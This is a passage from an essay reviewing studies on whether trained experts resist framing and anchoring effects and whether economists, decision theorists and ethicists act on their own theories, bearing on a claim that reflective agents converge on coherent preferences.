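The psychologist David Mandel has argued that the two versions of the disease problem do not mean the same thing to readers. People may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "600 people will die" to mean at least 600. Program A is then better in the first version than in the second, so it makes sense to choose differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts on framing should know that the numbers are exact. They also point out that if Mandel were right, the wording would influence answers to the second question as much as answers to the first, but it influenced them less. Subjects had already answered a similar question with the opposite wording, and their choices on the second were closer to an even split. Some had probably noticed the similarity and tried to give matching answers.

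Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, makes a different objection, aimed at the earlier experiments. Philosophers have met these cases many times, so most of them could repeat opinions they already held, and most apparently did. By Rini's count, the manipulations swayed between a quarter and a half of them. Those who wavered may have been reporting fleeting reactions, which a careful philosopher would not build a theory on. This is a reasonable defence of philosophical practice, but it helps the convergence claim less. Philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand were no steadier than the rest, so they had apparently misjudged how settled their views were.

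Most of these subjects saw no direct conflict between their answers, and nobody asked them to resolve one. The experiments therefore show that training does not prevent framing effects, but they don't show that philosophers would defend their answers if they saw both versions side by side. In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* (2025), the philosopher Joshua Knobe reports that the safe program still seems right to him in one version and the risky program in the other, although he is certain that they cannot both be right. He compares this to a visual illusion that persists after the viewer knows about it. Someone with conflicting intuitions can still choose consistently by overruling one of them, much as Savage overruled his attraction to Gamble 4. But they have to notice the conflict first, and in ordinary life people usually see only one description of a choice.

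### Effects that failed and effects that held up

Some reported biases among philosophers have not held up. In *Moral intuitions*, Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) asked 62 philosophers about a traveller whom an army captain invites to shoot one of twenty captives so that the others can go free. When the traveller was "you", 36% thought there was an obligation to shoot, but when he was a man called Jim, only 9% did. Forty undergraduates showed the opposite pattern, with 19% seeing an obligation for "you" and 53% for Jim. Hardly any moral theory makes the obligation depend on whether the traveller is the reader, so this looked like another bias that training had failed to remove.

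But Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, found no such effect in either group in a larger experiment, and they think it probably does not exist. They compared ethicists and laypeople on five framing effects in all. Overall, the wording influenced both groups. The influence was somewhat smaller among ethicists, but the difference was not statistically significant. The disease problem again produced the largest effect and clearly affected the ethicists.

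The ethicists did better on a case about a man on a pier who could save five swimmers by luring a shark toward a fisherman. Laypeople were more likely to agree that he should do it when the question mentioned saving the five than when it mentioned killing the fisherman, but the wording had no significant effect on the ethicists' answers. Horvath and Wiegmann count this as a real advantage, but they see no way to predict which biases ethicists will resist.

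Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, describes an experiment that he, Wiegmann and a colleague ran on a version of Push. Some subjects first saw only two options, pushing and doing nothing, while others first saw these two along with four more. The extra options changed how ethicists judged the original two, but had no significant effect on laypeople. This is close to a violation of the axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Most subjects in the Ohio experiment wanted to follow that axiom and returned to it after breaking it.

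### A $50 penalty for economists

The philosophers had nothing to lose by answering inconsistently, so they may not have tried very hard. Gächter, Orzen and colleagues (2007), in *Are Experimental Economists Prone to Framing Effects?*, tested people who study such effects for a living, with real money at stake. Their subjects were 120 researchers, mostly experimental economists, who had submitted papers to a 2006 conference in Nottingham and did not know they were in an experiment. Half received an email offering a discounted registration fee until 10 July, and the other half received one announcing a penalty for registering after that date. Either way, registering late cost $50 more.

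Among the 75 senior researchers, 88% of those who read about a discount registered early, compared with 81% of those who read about a penalty, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the 45 PhD students, 67% registered early after reading about a discount and 93% after reading about a penalty. Gächter and colleagues conclude that junior experimental economists are prone to framing effects but senior ones are not.

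That is a strong conclusion for such a small sample. Six of the 18 students in the discount group registered late, compared with two of the 27 in the penalty group. If one of those six had registered on time, the difference among students would no longer have been statistically significant. In a separate analysis that controlled for gender and location, the effect of the wording did differ between juniors and seniors. But the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect on the seniors.

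Even if the gap is real, experience with economics may not explain it. The senior researchers were faculty members, who had probably registered for many more conferences than the students. They may also have had travel budgets or settled habits about deadlines. People who are easily swayed may also be less likely to stay in the field. The experiment took place at a single moment, so it cannot show whether anyone became more consistent. It also concerned only one small, familiar decision. The next section covers how economists manage the rest of their money.

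### Doctors, estate agents and judges

In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues gave physicians figures on two treatments for lung cancer. Surgery offered a better chance of surviving five years, but 10 of every 100 patients died during or soon after the operation, while none died during radiation. 84% of the physicians preferred surgery when the figures gave the number of patients still alive at each stage, but only 50% did when they gave the number who had died.

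Framing effects have replicated well since then. Knobe contrasts them with priming effects, such as the supposed influence of a dirty desk on moral judgment, which have repeatedly failed to replicate. Physicians also don't seem unusual among professionals. A 1998 meta-analysis that Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite found no significant difference in framing effects between groups of subjects. In a 2014 experiment, intelligence analysts were more susceptible to framing in the disease problem than college students were.

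In the best-known experiment on anchoring in professionals, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents in Tucson, Arizona, inspect a house and estimate its value. The agents received the same information, except that some saw an asking price of $65,900 and others saw one of $83,900. The first group's average valuation was about $67,800 and the second group's was about $75,200. The gap between the valuations was 41% of the gap between the asking prices, compared with 48% for business students who did the same task. Most agents did not mention the asking price when they explained how they reached their figure.

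But unlike an arbitrary number, an asking price may reflect things the seller knows about a house that a visitor can't see, so a sensible agent might give it some weight. If the agents made a mistake, it was giving the price too much weight or not realizing they were using it.

Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack found in 2006 that even a dice roll could sway the sentences legal professionals chose. They had German legal professionals read about a shoplifter, roll a pair of loaded dice that always came to 3 or 9, and consider that number of months as a possible sentence. Those who rolled 9 then gave an average sentence of about eight months, compared with about five for those who rolled 3. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals’ Decision-Making* describes another experiment, in which judges considered a personal injury case. Judges who first had to rule on whether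 the claim met a $75,000 minimum awarded an average of $882,000, while judges who had not considered that figure awarded $1,249,000.

Anchoring is among the better-supported findings in psychology, but its strength varies. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found an average difference between high and low anchors of about 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect that correcting for unpublished failures does not make small. The effect is weak or absent when people see a number without comparing it to anything. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) note in *Anchoring in Economics* that later experiments on the prices people would pay or accept for goods found weaker and less consistent effects than early ones. In law, according to *The debiasing paradox*, a meta-analysis of 45 experiments found larger effects for relevant anchors than for irrelevant ones. A prosecutor's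 demand should therefore sway a judge more than dice do. The dice result is evidence that arbitrary numbers can influence sentences, but weaker evidence of how much they usually do.

### The expertise defence

Defenders of philosophical intuition used to reply to experiments on students that only trained philosophers' judgments matter. This expertise defence has become harder to maintain now that researchers have tested philosophers. But philosophers may have been the wrong experts to test. Research on chess, music and mathematics suggests that people become experts by practising on many cases and getting quick, clear feedback, as strong chess players do for decades. Horvath calculates that an average club player has about a 0.6% chance of beating an international master, and he finds no comparable difference between philosophers and laypeople in judging hypothetical cases. Chess masters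 still show order effects when they solve chess problems, but in one experiment grandmasters did not. Experts may therefore be able to escape such effects, but only at a very high level of skill.

Ethics provides almost none of this feedback. No one can tell a philosopher that yesterday's answer to the trolley problem was wrong, and Schmittat and Burgmer (2020) argue in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise* that moral expertise is therefore unlikely to develop to a high standard. Judges get little more feedback. An appeal may overturn a sentence months later, but there is no independent measure of how long it should have been. Estate agents do eventually see a sale price, though the asking price may have influenced the buyer too. Feedback in medicine depends on the specialty. An anaesthetist sees within minutes whether a dose was right, whereas a doctor choosing between cancer treatments may wait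 five years for a result and never see how the other treatment would have turned out. Registering for a conference may have the clearest feedback of all the decisions in these experiments, since anyone who is late pays $50 more. The senior researchers, who had probably registered most often, showed no clear effect of the wording, but neither did the ethicists in the shark case, who had no such feedback.

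If the senior researchers did better than the students because of feedback, their result gives only limited support to the convergence claim, which is about self-examination. Philosophers examine their own judgments more than almost anyone, yet this did little to protect them from these effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training with feedback, or changing how choices are presented, might work better than logical training or instructions to reflect.

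Even prompt feedback can fail to reveal a framing effect, because it shows how a decision turned out, not how the person reached it. A surgeon who learns that her patient died after an operation still does not know that she would have recommended radiation if the same statistics had listed deaths instead of survivors. To find that out, she would have to answer both versions and compare her answers.

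## Do economists and decision theorists use their theories in their own lives?

The senior economists registered for the conference the same way under either wording, but they had only $50 at stake. Choosing a job or investing a pension matters far more, and theorists have explicit advice about both. If people who know a theory of rational choice come to live by it, they should follow it when they make these larger decisions themselves.

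A theorist who ignores the theory can still be coherent. As the hospital administrator example showed, people's choices can fit a utility function even if they have never calculated anything. But theorists who never apply the theory to themselves give up one of the best ways to find their own inconsistencies.

### A job offer and a pension

Persi Diaconis, a statistician at Stanford, recalls in *The Problem of Thinking Too Much* (2003) that he once spent so long wondering whether to move to Harvard that he bored his friends. One of them reminded him that he was a leading decision theorist and suggested that he list the costs and benefits and roughly calculate his expected utility. Diaconis blurted out, "Come on, Sandy, this is serious."

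The story has become a famous joke about decision theory, but Diaconis added that he now thinks he should have made the list. He compares making it to tossing a coin over a hard choice and realizing, while the coin is in the air, which side you are hoping for. He had not yet worked out what he wanted, which is where expected utility theory starts, and the list could have helped him do that even if he didn't expect it to give him the right total.

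Harry Markowitz shared the 1990 Nobel Prize in economics for his mathematical theory of diversification. The theory is about portfolios, not preferences in general, and investors can use it to find the mix of assets with the highest expected return for a given amount of risk. In the 1950s, soon after publishing it, he divided his own pension contributions between stocks and bonds without doing the calculation. He pictured how he would feel if stocks soared and he had none, or if they crashed and he had nothing else, and he split the contributions equally to "minimize my future regret".

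That rule can conflict with expected utility theory. Suppose stocks will return either 40 percentage points more than bonds or 40 points less. Someone who holds only stocks or only bonds could end up 40 points behind the better choice, while someone who splits the money equally will end up 20 points behind either way. The equal split minimizes the largest possible regret even if stocks are nine times as likely to beat bonds as to trail them. An expected utility maximizer would take those odds into account, even if they counted regret as part of the outcome.

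Zweig, the journalist who recorded Markowitz's remark, complains in *What Harry Markowitz Meant* that people online have wrongly dated the decision to just after the 1987 crash, taken it as proof that Markowitz couldn't use his own formulas, or claimed that he still invested that way. In 2009 Markowitz said that he no longer did. He now spread his money among types of asset "like efficient portfolios I have seen", which sounds more like educated judgment than a fresh calculation.

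Markowitz also said that he "should have" done the calculation, so he was admitting a lapse, not rejecting his theory. We can't infer from either story how common such lapses are, since people rarely repeat stories about theorists who did the calculation and followed it. Systematic studies of decision theorists' own choices are hard to find. The closest evidence is about economists and finance professionals, mostly as investors (a later section covers economists' beliefs about cancer screening).

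### How finance professors invest

Many finance professors teach that the stock market is efficient, meaning that prices already reflect what investors can know. If so, trying to pick winning stocks is generally a waste of effort. *Confidence, opinions of market efficiency, and investment behavior of finance professors* (Doran, Peterson and Wright, 2010) surveyed American finance professors about their views of market efficiency and their own investments. According to CXO Advisory's *How Finance Professors Invest*, 642 of the 4,525 professors approached gave usable answers, about one in seven.

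Most of the professors Doran and colleagues surveyed thought the market was at least fairly efficient, and passive investors outnumbered active ones two to one. But their opinions about efficiency were almost entirely unrelated to how they traded. Their trading depended on how confident they were of beating the market, as it does for amateurs.

CXO Advisory's *Do Finance Professors Believe in Market Efficiency?* breaks down the responses from an earlier version of the work. The other 36% of respondents took no clear position on efficiency or on their goals.

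| | Tries to beat the market | Does not try |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts that the market is efficient | 10% | 27% |
| Rejects that the market is efficient | 15% | 12% |

These figures suggest a closer link between belief and practice than the headline result does. Among professors with clear positions, 27% of those who accepted market efficiency tried to beat the market, compared with 56% of those who rejected it. Confidence might explain the difference, because professors who trust their own stock-picking are more likely both to think the market can be beaten and to try to beat it. The table also covers the professors' goals, which may not match their actual trades.

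CXO Advisory counts both the 10% and the 12% as people whose goals contradict their beliefs, but the 12% can consistently think that the market makes mistakes and doubt that they can find them. The 10% are harder to defend, though they may enjoy picking stocks or believe that they are exceptions to a rule that holds for nearly everyone else. That belief wouldn't violate any axiom, though it is probably wrong.

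According to Newswise's *Study Reveals Personal Investing Behavior of the Pros*, professors who trade actively rank the traditional asset-pricing models they teach among the least important considerations when choosing stocks. They rely most on simple facts such as a company's size, the ratio of its share price to its earnings, and how the price has moved over the past six or twelve months.

Another survey from 2007 found that finance professors followed theory more closely than the public did in owning stocks. Standard models imply that everyone should own some stocks if stocks are expected to return more than safe assets, since a small enough holding adds very little risk. The 1,368 professors surveyed were significantly more likely to own stocks than the 4,160 respondents to the Federal Reserve's survey of American households. Whether the professors owned any did not depend on how their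 past investments had turned out or on their short-term forecasts, and the researchers concluded that they were less prone to certain biases than the general public.

A significant number of the professors owned no stocks, though they presumably knew the argument for owning them. The researchers took this as a reason to doubt that staying out of the market is always a mistake. They may be right, but nobody had asked these professors to defend their choice, so the professors may have rejected the argument or just never got round to acting on it.

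### Fund managers' private portfolios

*Do financial experts make better investment decisions?* (Bodnaruk and Simonov, 2015) examines the private portfolios of mutual fund managers. It uses Swedish tax records, which, unlike surveys, don't depend on what investors choose to report. The sample covered 84 managers, almost 40% of those in Sweden, from July 2001 to June 2007, according to *Do Mutual Fund Managers Make Better Personal Investment Decisions?*. Bodnaruk and Simonov compared each manager with investors outside the profession who had similar wealth, income, age, education and family circumstances.

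The managers did not diversify better than their peers, and their returns were not higher by a statistically significant margin. Alpha Architect's *Do Financial Experts Make Better Investment Decisions?* (2014) puts the difference in returns at 0.09 percentage points a month. That would be about one point a year, enough to matter to an investor, so 84 managers may have been too few to detect a modest advantage. The managers did much better with stocks that their funds also held, but Bodnaruk and Simonov attribute this to better information about those companies.

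Returns are a poor measure of coherence, since a perfectly coherent investor may have no information that isn't already reflected in market prices. The managers' trades are a better clue. Like their peers, they tended to sell stocks that had risen and keep stocks that had fallen. The price an investor paid for a stock doesn't predict its future price, so, taxes aside, someone who wouldn't buy a fallen stock today has little reason to keep it.

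Roddel's *Financial experts no better than Average Joe investors, new study shows* quotes Bodnaruk as concluding that for "street-smart people, financial expertise has limited value." A reader of the Center for Retirement Research's *Investment Managers Are Human Too* objected that the managers might have been hedging the risk in their jobs. A fund manager's salary already depends on the stock market, so a private portfolio that looks badly chosen may make sense as part of the manager's whole financial position. Hedging could explain some odd holdings, but it is less clear why it would lead managers to sell their winning investments and keep their losing ones.

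### Sunk costs and a free concert ticket

A sunk cost is money that someone has spent and cannot get back, and economists teach that it should not affect what the person does next. Suppose you have bought tickets to a basketball game in another city, but the star is not playing, the opponents are weak, and it has started to snow. By this rule, you should stay home if you would have stayed home with free tickets.

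In *Can Reasoning Be Taught?*, the psychologist Richard Nisbett describes a 1993 study in which he, Larrick and Morgan gave economists, biologists and humanities professors at the University of Michigan problems about public policy and everyday life. One problem asked about the university's decision to replace an old hospital that had been very expensive to build. Another asked whether to walk out of a bad film. The economists were much more likely than the others to follow cost-benefit rules, in personal choices as well as in policy.

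The Swedish managers held on to losing stocks even though their training should have taught them the same rule. The results may differ partly because Nisbett's subjects were answering questions, and economists know which answer their profession considers correct. An economist who says they would leave a bad film may in fact stay. The data on the managers came from tax records, which show what they did with their money.

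Economics may also attract people who already think in terms of costs and benefits. The biologists and humanities professors did little better than their students, so a long academic career alone does not seem to be enough. Undergraduates who had taken one economics course did no better than those who had taken none.

But Larrick, Morgan and Nisbett (1990), in *Teaching the Use of Cost-Benefit Reasoning in Everyday Life*, found that brief training in cost-benefit rules changed both people's reasoning and the behaviour they reported. Nisbett says the sessions took less than an hour. Two weeks later, callers posing as opinion pollsters asked the students about quite different problems, and those with training still used the rules more than those without. The training was assigned at random, so selection can't explain the result, though it may still account for part of the gap between economists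 and other professors.

A more recent classroom study fits this picture but is weaker evidence. Milovanska-Farrington and Mateer (2025), in *Does Learning Economics Make You Less Susceptible to the Sunk Cost Fallacy?*, gave 256 students at the University of Texas at Austin eight problems about sunk costs, scored from 0 (no bias) to 40. The average fell from 10.4 at the start of the course to 8.8 right after a 10-to-12-minute lesson on the subject. Economics majors started at 10.6, about the same as students outside economics and business (10.7), and ended at 7.6, the lowest of any group. The similar starting scores are some evidence against the idea that people less prone to the fallacy choose economics, but only 41 of the students were economics majors. The study also had no untrained comparison group, and the students had just heard what their instructor thought of sunk costs.

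Nisbett reports that professors who used the rules more had higher salaries and bigger raises, and that students who used them more had better grades than their test scores would predict. Using the rules may have helped them, but organized, ambitious people could also be more likely both to use the rules and to do well for other reasons.

Economists do much worse on opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that someone gives up. In *Do Economists Recognize an Opportunity Cost When They See One?*, Ferraro and Taylor (2005) asked 199 economists and doctoral students at the profession's annual meetings a question adapted from an introductory textbook: You have won a free ticket to an Eric Clapton concert, which you can't resell. Your next-best option that night is a Bob Dylan concert. A Dylan ticket costs $40, and you would pay up to $50 to see him. What is the opportunity cost of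 seeing Clapton?

The textbook answer is $10, because by missing Dylan you give up something worth $50 to you but save the $40 ticket price. Only 22% chose it, fewer than chose $0 (25%), $40 (26%) or $50 (28%). People who had taught introductory economics did not do significantly better than those who had not.

Potter and Sanders later replied that the question was ambiguous. Colleagues of Ferraro and Taylor had already raised a similar objection, suggesting that people who answered $50 meant the gross cost, before subtracting the price of the ticket. Ferraro and Taylor pointed out that this could not explain why half the sample chose $0 or $40. Counting both $10 and $50 as correct would raise the share of correct answers to 49%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

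Still, the question tests whether economists can apply a definition, not how they would spend the evening. Someone who values the Clapton concert at $30 should go, since seeing Dylan would leave them only $10 better off. An economist who believed that seeing Clapton cost $50, and acted on that belief, would wrongly choose Dylan. But most people would probably compare the two evenings directly, and could choose correctly even if they disagreed about what to call the $10.

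### Why theorists might leave the theory at work

One explanation is that the theory needs information that people don't have. To calculate the expected utility of moving to Harvard, Diaconis would have needed probabilities for how his work and friendships would go there, and utilities for each result. Trying harder to supply such numbers can make matters worse. In Diaconis's example of predicting coin tosses, if you treat the order of past results as irrelevant, a simple formula soon brings your predictions close to the observed share of heads. If you try to improve the formula by including each toss's speed and spin, you need a probability distribution over all possible distributions of speed and spin. Experts have proposed starting assumptions for such problems, some of which make a person more and more certain of the wrong answer as the data accumulate.

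Simple rules may also do nearly as well as the theory with much less effort. Suppose you want to divide objects between two suitcases as evenly as possible. No known method is sure to find the best division without, in effect, trying them all, and fifty objects allow more than 500 trillion. The mathematician Ron Graham suggested taking the objects from heaviest to lightest and putting each in whichever case is lighter so far. With weights of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, this gives cases of 7 and 5, although 6 and 6 is possible. Graham proved that the heavier case is never more than a sixth heavier than it would be in the best division, which gives a person packing this way a good reason not to optimize. Theorists who use rules of thumb to choose a job or a pension have no such guarantee, so they have to trust that the rules are good enough.

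Some theorists never meant the theory to make their decisions for them. The statistician Andrew Gelman argues that the Diaconis story misses the point, in a comment on *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, a post by Jessica on his blog. He says that if the calculation recommends something you don't want to do, you can go back and find which of your assumptions was wrong. He also thinks that formal analysis is most useful in institutions, where people must justify decisions to others. This use of the theory still pushes a person toward coherence, because they must change either their choice or their assumptions. But it gives considerable weight to the person's original inclination, whereas Savage overruled his own when he corrected his answer to Allais.

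Other winners of the Nobel Prize in economics have admitted neglecting their pensions. In the Los Angeles Times article *Experts Are at a Loss on Investing*, Clive Granger said that he would rather enjoy his income than bother about investments, and Daniel Kahneman said that thinking about his savings "could make me poorer or more miserable or both." Both thought optimizing was not worth the trouble. George Akerlof said he knew it was "utterly stupid" to keep a substantial part of his retirement savings in a low-interest money market account, but he couldn't decide what else to do with it.

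Whether Akerlof was incoherent depends on what a preference is. If preferences are just choices, he preferred the money market account and had nothing to correct. If they are judgments about which option is better, he had noticed that he was acting against his own judgment and still left the money where it was.

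## Do ethicists live by the ethics they teach?

Akerlof left his savings where they were even though he thought it was stupid. Ethicists, the philosophers who specialize in moral questions, also have many chances to act against their own judgment. They argue professionally about what people owe to animals and strangers, and they have to decide what to eat and how much to give away.

Studies of ethicists' conduct measure whether ethicists act on their stated views, not whether their preferences are coherent. They are still relevant because the convergence claim requires reflection to change what people do as well as what they say. If years of reflection ever change conduct, ethicists are a good group in which to look for that change.

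### A survey of 573 professors

Eric Schwitzgebel, who also ran the boxcar experiments on philosophers, has studied ethicists' behaviour for years with the philosopher Joshua Rust. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014) reports their largest survey, which compared 198 ethicists with 208 philosophers in other fields and 167 professors in other departments. The professors first rated actions on a nine-point scale from very morally bad to very morally good. Then they reported their own behaviour on the same subjects: paying dues to an academic society, voting, keeping in touch with their mothers, eating meat, donating blood and organs, answering students' emails and giving to charity. At the end, Schwitzgebel and Rust asked them whether they had answered honestly.

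The groups differed most in their opinions about eating the meat of mammals, such as beef or pork. An earlier draft, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), has these figures:

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say regularly eating it is morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Average meals with it per week | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
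| Report eating none in a typical week | 27% | 20% | 13% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but they were not much less likely to have eaten it at their last dinner, and the difference could be chance. They look better on the two weekly measures, where the groups differed by a statistically significant amount. But people seem to have understated how much meat they ate in a week. Of the professors who said they ate meat once a week, 21% had eaten it the evening before they were surveyed or at their most recent dinner. If their answers were accurate, at most one in seven (about 14%) would have. Meat eating is harder to understate when the question is about the last dinner, though one dinner is a crude measure of anyone's diet.

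The ethicists may be less hypocritical than the table suggests. Among those who condemned eating meat, 27% had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 52% of those who did not condemn it. The figures for professors outside philosophy were almost the same, at 23% and 51%. If 60% of those professors had condemned meat, as the ethicists did, and the rate of meat-eating within each group had stayed the same, about 34% of them would have eaten it instead of 45%. That is close to the ethicists' 37%. So the ethicists' stricter opinions may go with about the same moderate restraint as those opinions do in other people. It is harder to explain why the other philosophers, who condemned meat less often, were no more likely than the ethicists to have eaten it at dinner.

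The gap between ethicists' strict opinions and their conduct is clearer for charity. Only 9% of ethicists said that a typical professor need not give anything, compared with about a quarter of other philosophers and of professors outside philosophy. Among those who named a figure above zero, ethicists thought a professor should give 5.9% of their income on average, and the others 4.8%. But ethicists who gave anything reported giving 3.7%, almost the same as donors outside philosophy (3.6%), though more than donors among the other philosophers (2.6%). Ethicists' opinions about how much a professor should give were also less correlated with their own giving (0.33) than those of professors outside philosophy (0.62).

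Schwitzgebel and Rust also offered half of the people they contacted a $10 donation to charity for completing the survey. Ethicists responded at the same rate, 59%, with or without the offer.

### Three emails and the voting rolls

People may misreport their own virtues, so Schwitzgebel and Rust compared some of the answers with what the professors had done. Over most of a year, they sent professors up to three emails that appeared to come from students, asking about things like office hours or declaring a major. More than four in five professors in each group said it was bad not to answer students' emails consistently. On average, ethicists answered 1.9 of the three emails, other philosophers 1.8 and professors in other departments 1.9.

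The professors' descriptions of themselves did little to predict who would reply. Of the 122 who said they answered every student email, and who had certainly received all three emails, only 31% answered all three. Some professors later said they had taken "student" to mean a student whose name they recognized, which may explain part of the gap.

The professors did better on voting. Nearly everyone who claimed to have voted in the 2008 presidential election had done so, and ethicists, other philosophers and professors outside philosophy voted about equally often over the years. Ethicists' opinions about voting matched their behaviour more closely than the other groups' did. The correlation between how highly they rated voting and how often they voted was 0.36 for ethicists, 0.14 for other philosophers and 0.01 for professors outside philosophy. But on keeping in touch with one's mother, the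 other philosophers were the most consistent. When Schwitzgebel and Rust pooled all the topics, the correlation between calling something good or bad and acting accordingly was 0.16 for ethicists and 0.15 for each of the other groups.

Their other studies, such as those of courtesy at conferences and of how philosophers rate their colleagues' overall conduct, mostly had similar results. Environmental ethicists left less rubbish in their meeting rooms than other philosophers, while ethics books seem to go missing from libraries more often than other philosophy books. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust review this work and conclude that ethicists on average behave no differently from comparable professors.

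### German-speaking countries and China

Schönegger and Wagner (2019), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries, using only self-reports. Ethicists again behaved no better overall than other professors. Their opinions were not reliably stricter either, and on some issues ethicists and other philosophers were more lenient than professors in other fields. The exception was vegetarianism, where ethicists both held stricter views and reported eating less meat.

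This result differs less from the American ones than it seems, because American ethicists also reported eating less meat per week. But only the German-speaking ethicists were also less likely to report eating meat at their last dinner.

Hou, Ding and Yu (2022), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, repeated the survey in mainland China and added questions about Confucian virtues, such as keeping appointments and not lying. They too found few differences between ethicists and others. Only five of their 368 respondents called eating meat morally bad, and most considered it neutral. Ethicists reported an average of 5.2 meals with meat that week, compared with 6.6 for professors outside philosophy. Moral disapproval can hardly explain much of this gap, since almost none of the ethicists condemned meat. As in the American survey, the groups did not clearly differ in what they ate at their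 last dinner.

The other exception in China was academic dues, which 76% of ethicists said they paid, compared with 43% of other philosophers and 44% of professors outside philosophy. Hou and colleagues take this as support for the view that moral reflection improves conduct, and describe ethicists' attitude to dues as stricter than that of the non-philosophers. But ethicists were less likely than the non-philosophers to call paying dues morally good (55% against 71%), so reflection on the ethics of dues is unlikely to explain why more of them said they paid.

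The Chinese data are also the weakest of the three sets. Only 8% of the professors contacted replied, compared with 58% in the United States and about 30% in the German-speaking countries. Chinese ethicists reported giving more to charity than other philosophers, but this result depended on who counted as an ethicist. Hou and colleagues had first classed 187 of the respondents as ethicists based on the respondents' web pages, but 58 of them described themselves as something else.

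Chinese professors nevertheless tended to agree that philosophical reflection on morality improves behaviour, with an average answer of 7.4 on a scale where 5 was neutral and 9 was strong agreement. The German-speaking professors were close to neutral.

### A class that changed what students bought

Surveys of professors compare people who chose different careers, so a stronger test is to teach some people an ethical argument and see whether they act on it. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) ran this test with 1,143 students at the University of California, Riverside. Some read an article against eating factory-farmed meat, discussed it for fifty minutes, and received a link to an optional film. The others did the same with an article on charitable giving.

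The three researchers disagreed about what would happen. Peter Singer, who is famous for his arguments against eating meat, and Bradford Cokelet expected the students to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel, with the ethicists in mind, expected no detectable change.

Schwitzgebel was wrong. The researchers obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, roughly the price of a meal, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat-ethics group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. In an analysis that allowed for differences between individual students, the odds that a purchase contained meat were 28% lower after the class (95% confidence interval 3% to 46%). Most of the drop came from many students cutting back a little, and the researchers found only one who seemed to have become a vegetarian.

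A second measure showed no effect. Students also received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, and 90% of those who used it bought meat, whichever class they had taken. But only a third of the students used their vouchers, too few to rule out a modest effect.

The earlier study did not assign students to classes fully at random, and vegetarians led all its discussions about meat. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) replicated it with 730 more students, mostly with instructors who ate meat. The share of students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%. The researchers had receipts for only 113 of these students, but the share of their larger purchases that included meat fell from 51% to 42%, while it hardly changed among 226 students who had not taken the class. The share fell by about as much under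 instructors who ate meat as under vegetarians.

Half of the students also watched a film with footage from factory farms. In that group, the share of larger purchases that included meat fell from 51% to 37%. Among students who only read and talked, it fell from 50% to 47%, which could be chance, although that group's decline across purchases of all sizes (30% to 25%) was just statistically significant. The film did not make students any more likely to condemn eating meat. Argument may therefore be enough to change people's opinions, but vivid images may do more to change what they eat.

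It is unclear how long such changes last. The pandemic prevented Schwitzgebel and colleagues from tracking their students for a full year. They also describe an experiment by Jalil and colleagues, who gave economics students at Occidental College a lecture on how meat affects health and the climate. The share of meals with meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year. Faunalytics' *Saving The Planet, One Meal At A Time* describes the lecture's effects more favorably, as modest but sustained.

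### Why so little changes

*The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* (Rust and Schwitzgebel, 2013) presents its results as a challenge to the idea that explicit reasoning has much influence on how people act. The results have several possible explanations, with quite different implications for the convergence claim.

Schwitzgebel has proposed that most people aim to be about as good as their peers. On this view, an ethicist who concludes that eating meat is wrong but sees colleagues ordering steak feels entitled to do the same. Students are still finding out what their peers think, so a class discussion might change their idea of what is normal. There are signs of this in the second experiment, where students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The share who pledged ranged from 5% to 79% across discussion groups, and one instructor reported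 that after a student stood up and promised to do it, others seemed to follow. But the survey did not ask professors how they thought their colleagues behaved, so it does not test the proposal directly.

If this explanation is right, the ethicists are no evidence against the convergence claim. Someone who prefers being as good as the neighbours to being better at some cost can satisfy every axiom. (Whether people want to be more moral than they are is a subject for a later section.)

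Reflection may instead make people better at finding excuses. A philosopher who never votes could construct an argument that voting doesn't matter. If ethicists do this, their opinions should match their behaviour more closely than other people's do, because they would change their opinions to fit. This is consistent with the voting results but not the pooled ones, and on meat and charity the ethicists held the less convenient opinions. Even if it were true, it would be an odd counterexample, because rationalizing removes a conflict between opinion and behaviour, and the convergence claim allows either one to change.

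The measures may also be too weak to detect a real effect. Professors' accounts of their email habits were nearly worthless as evidence of what they did, and nobody knows how much more ethicists reflect on their own lives than other professors do. An ethicist may spend the day on whether moral facts exist without considering the ethics of what they eat. If the measures are too weak, the results should not change our confidence in the convergence claim.

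I find it most plausible that reflection changes conduct on some issues and not others.

 

Meat is a favourable case for changing behaviour through argument, because people choose what to eat several times a day and it is obvious how to act on the argument. Charity looks harder, since students who had read Singer's case for giving up luxuries to help the poor were slightly less inclined to plan on avoiding luxuries than students who had read about meat. Professors may also have settled habits because philosophy had already changed their behaviour, if it was going to, when they were undergraduates. On this account, reflection has a small and uneven effect on conduct, which fits Grace's weaker version of the convergence claim better than Omohundro's.

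The last step of the convergence argument, in which the agent changes itself, would fail if people discovered they were acting wrongly, wanted on balance to stop, and carried on. This explanation of the ethicists' behavior would be the most damaging to the argument, but their answers don't establish it. Someone who calls eating meat morally bad is naming one consideration, and as Hou and colleagues point out, people also have reasons of self-interest. An ethicist may think that eating meat is bad but that enjoying dinner matters more tonight.

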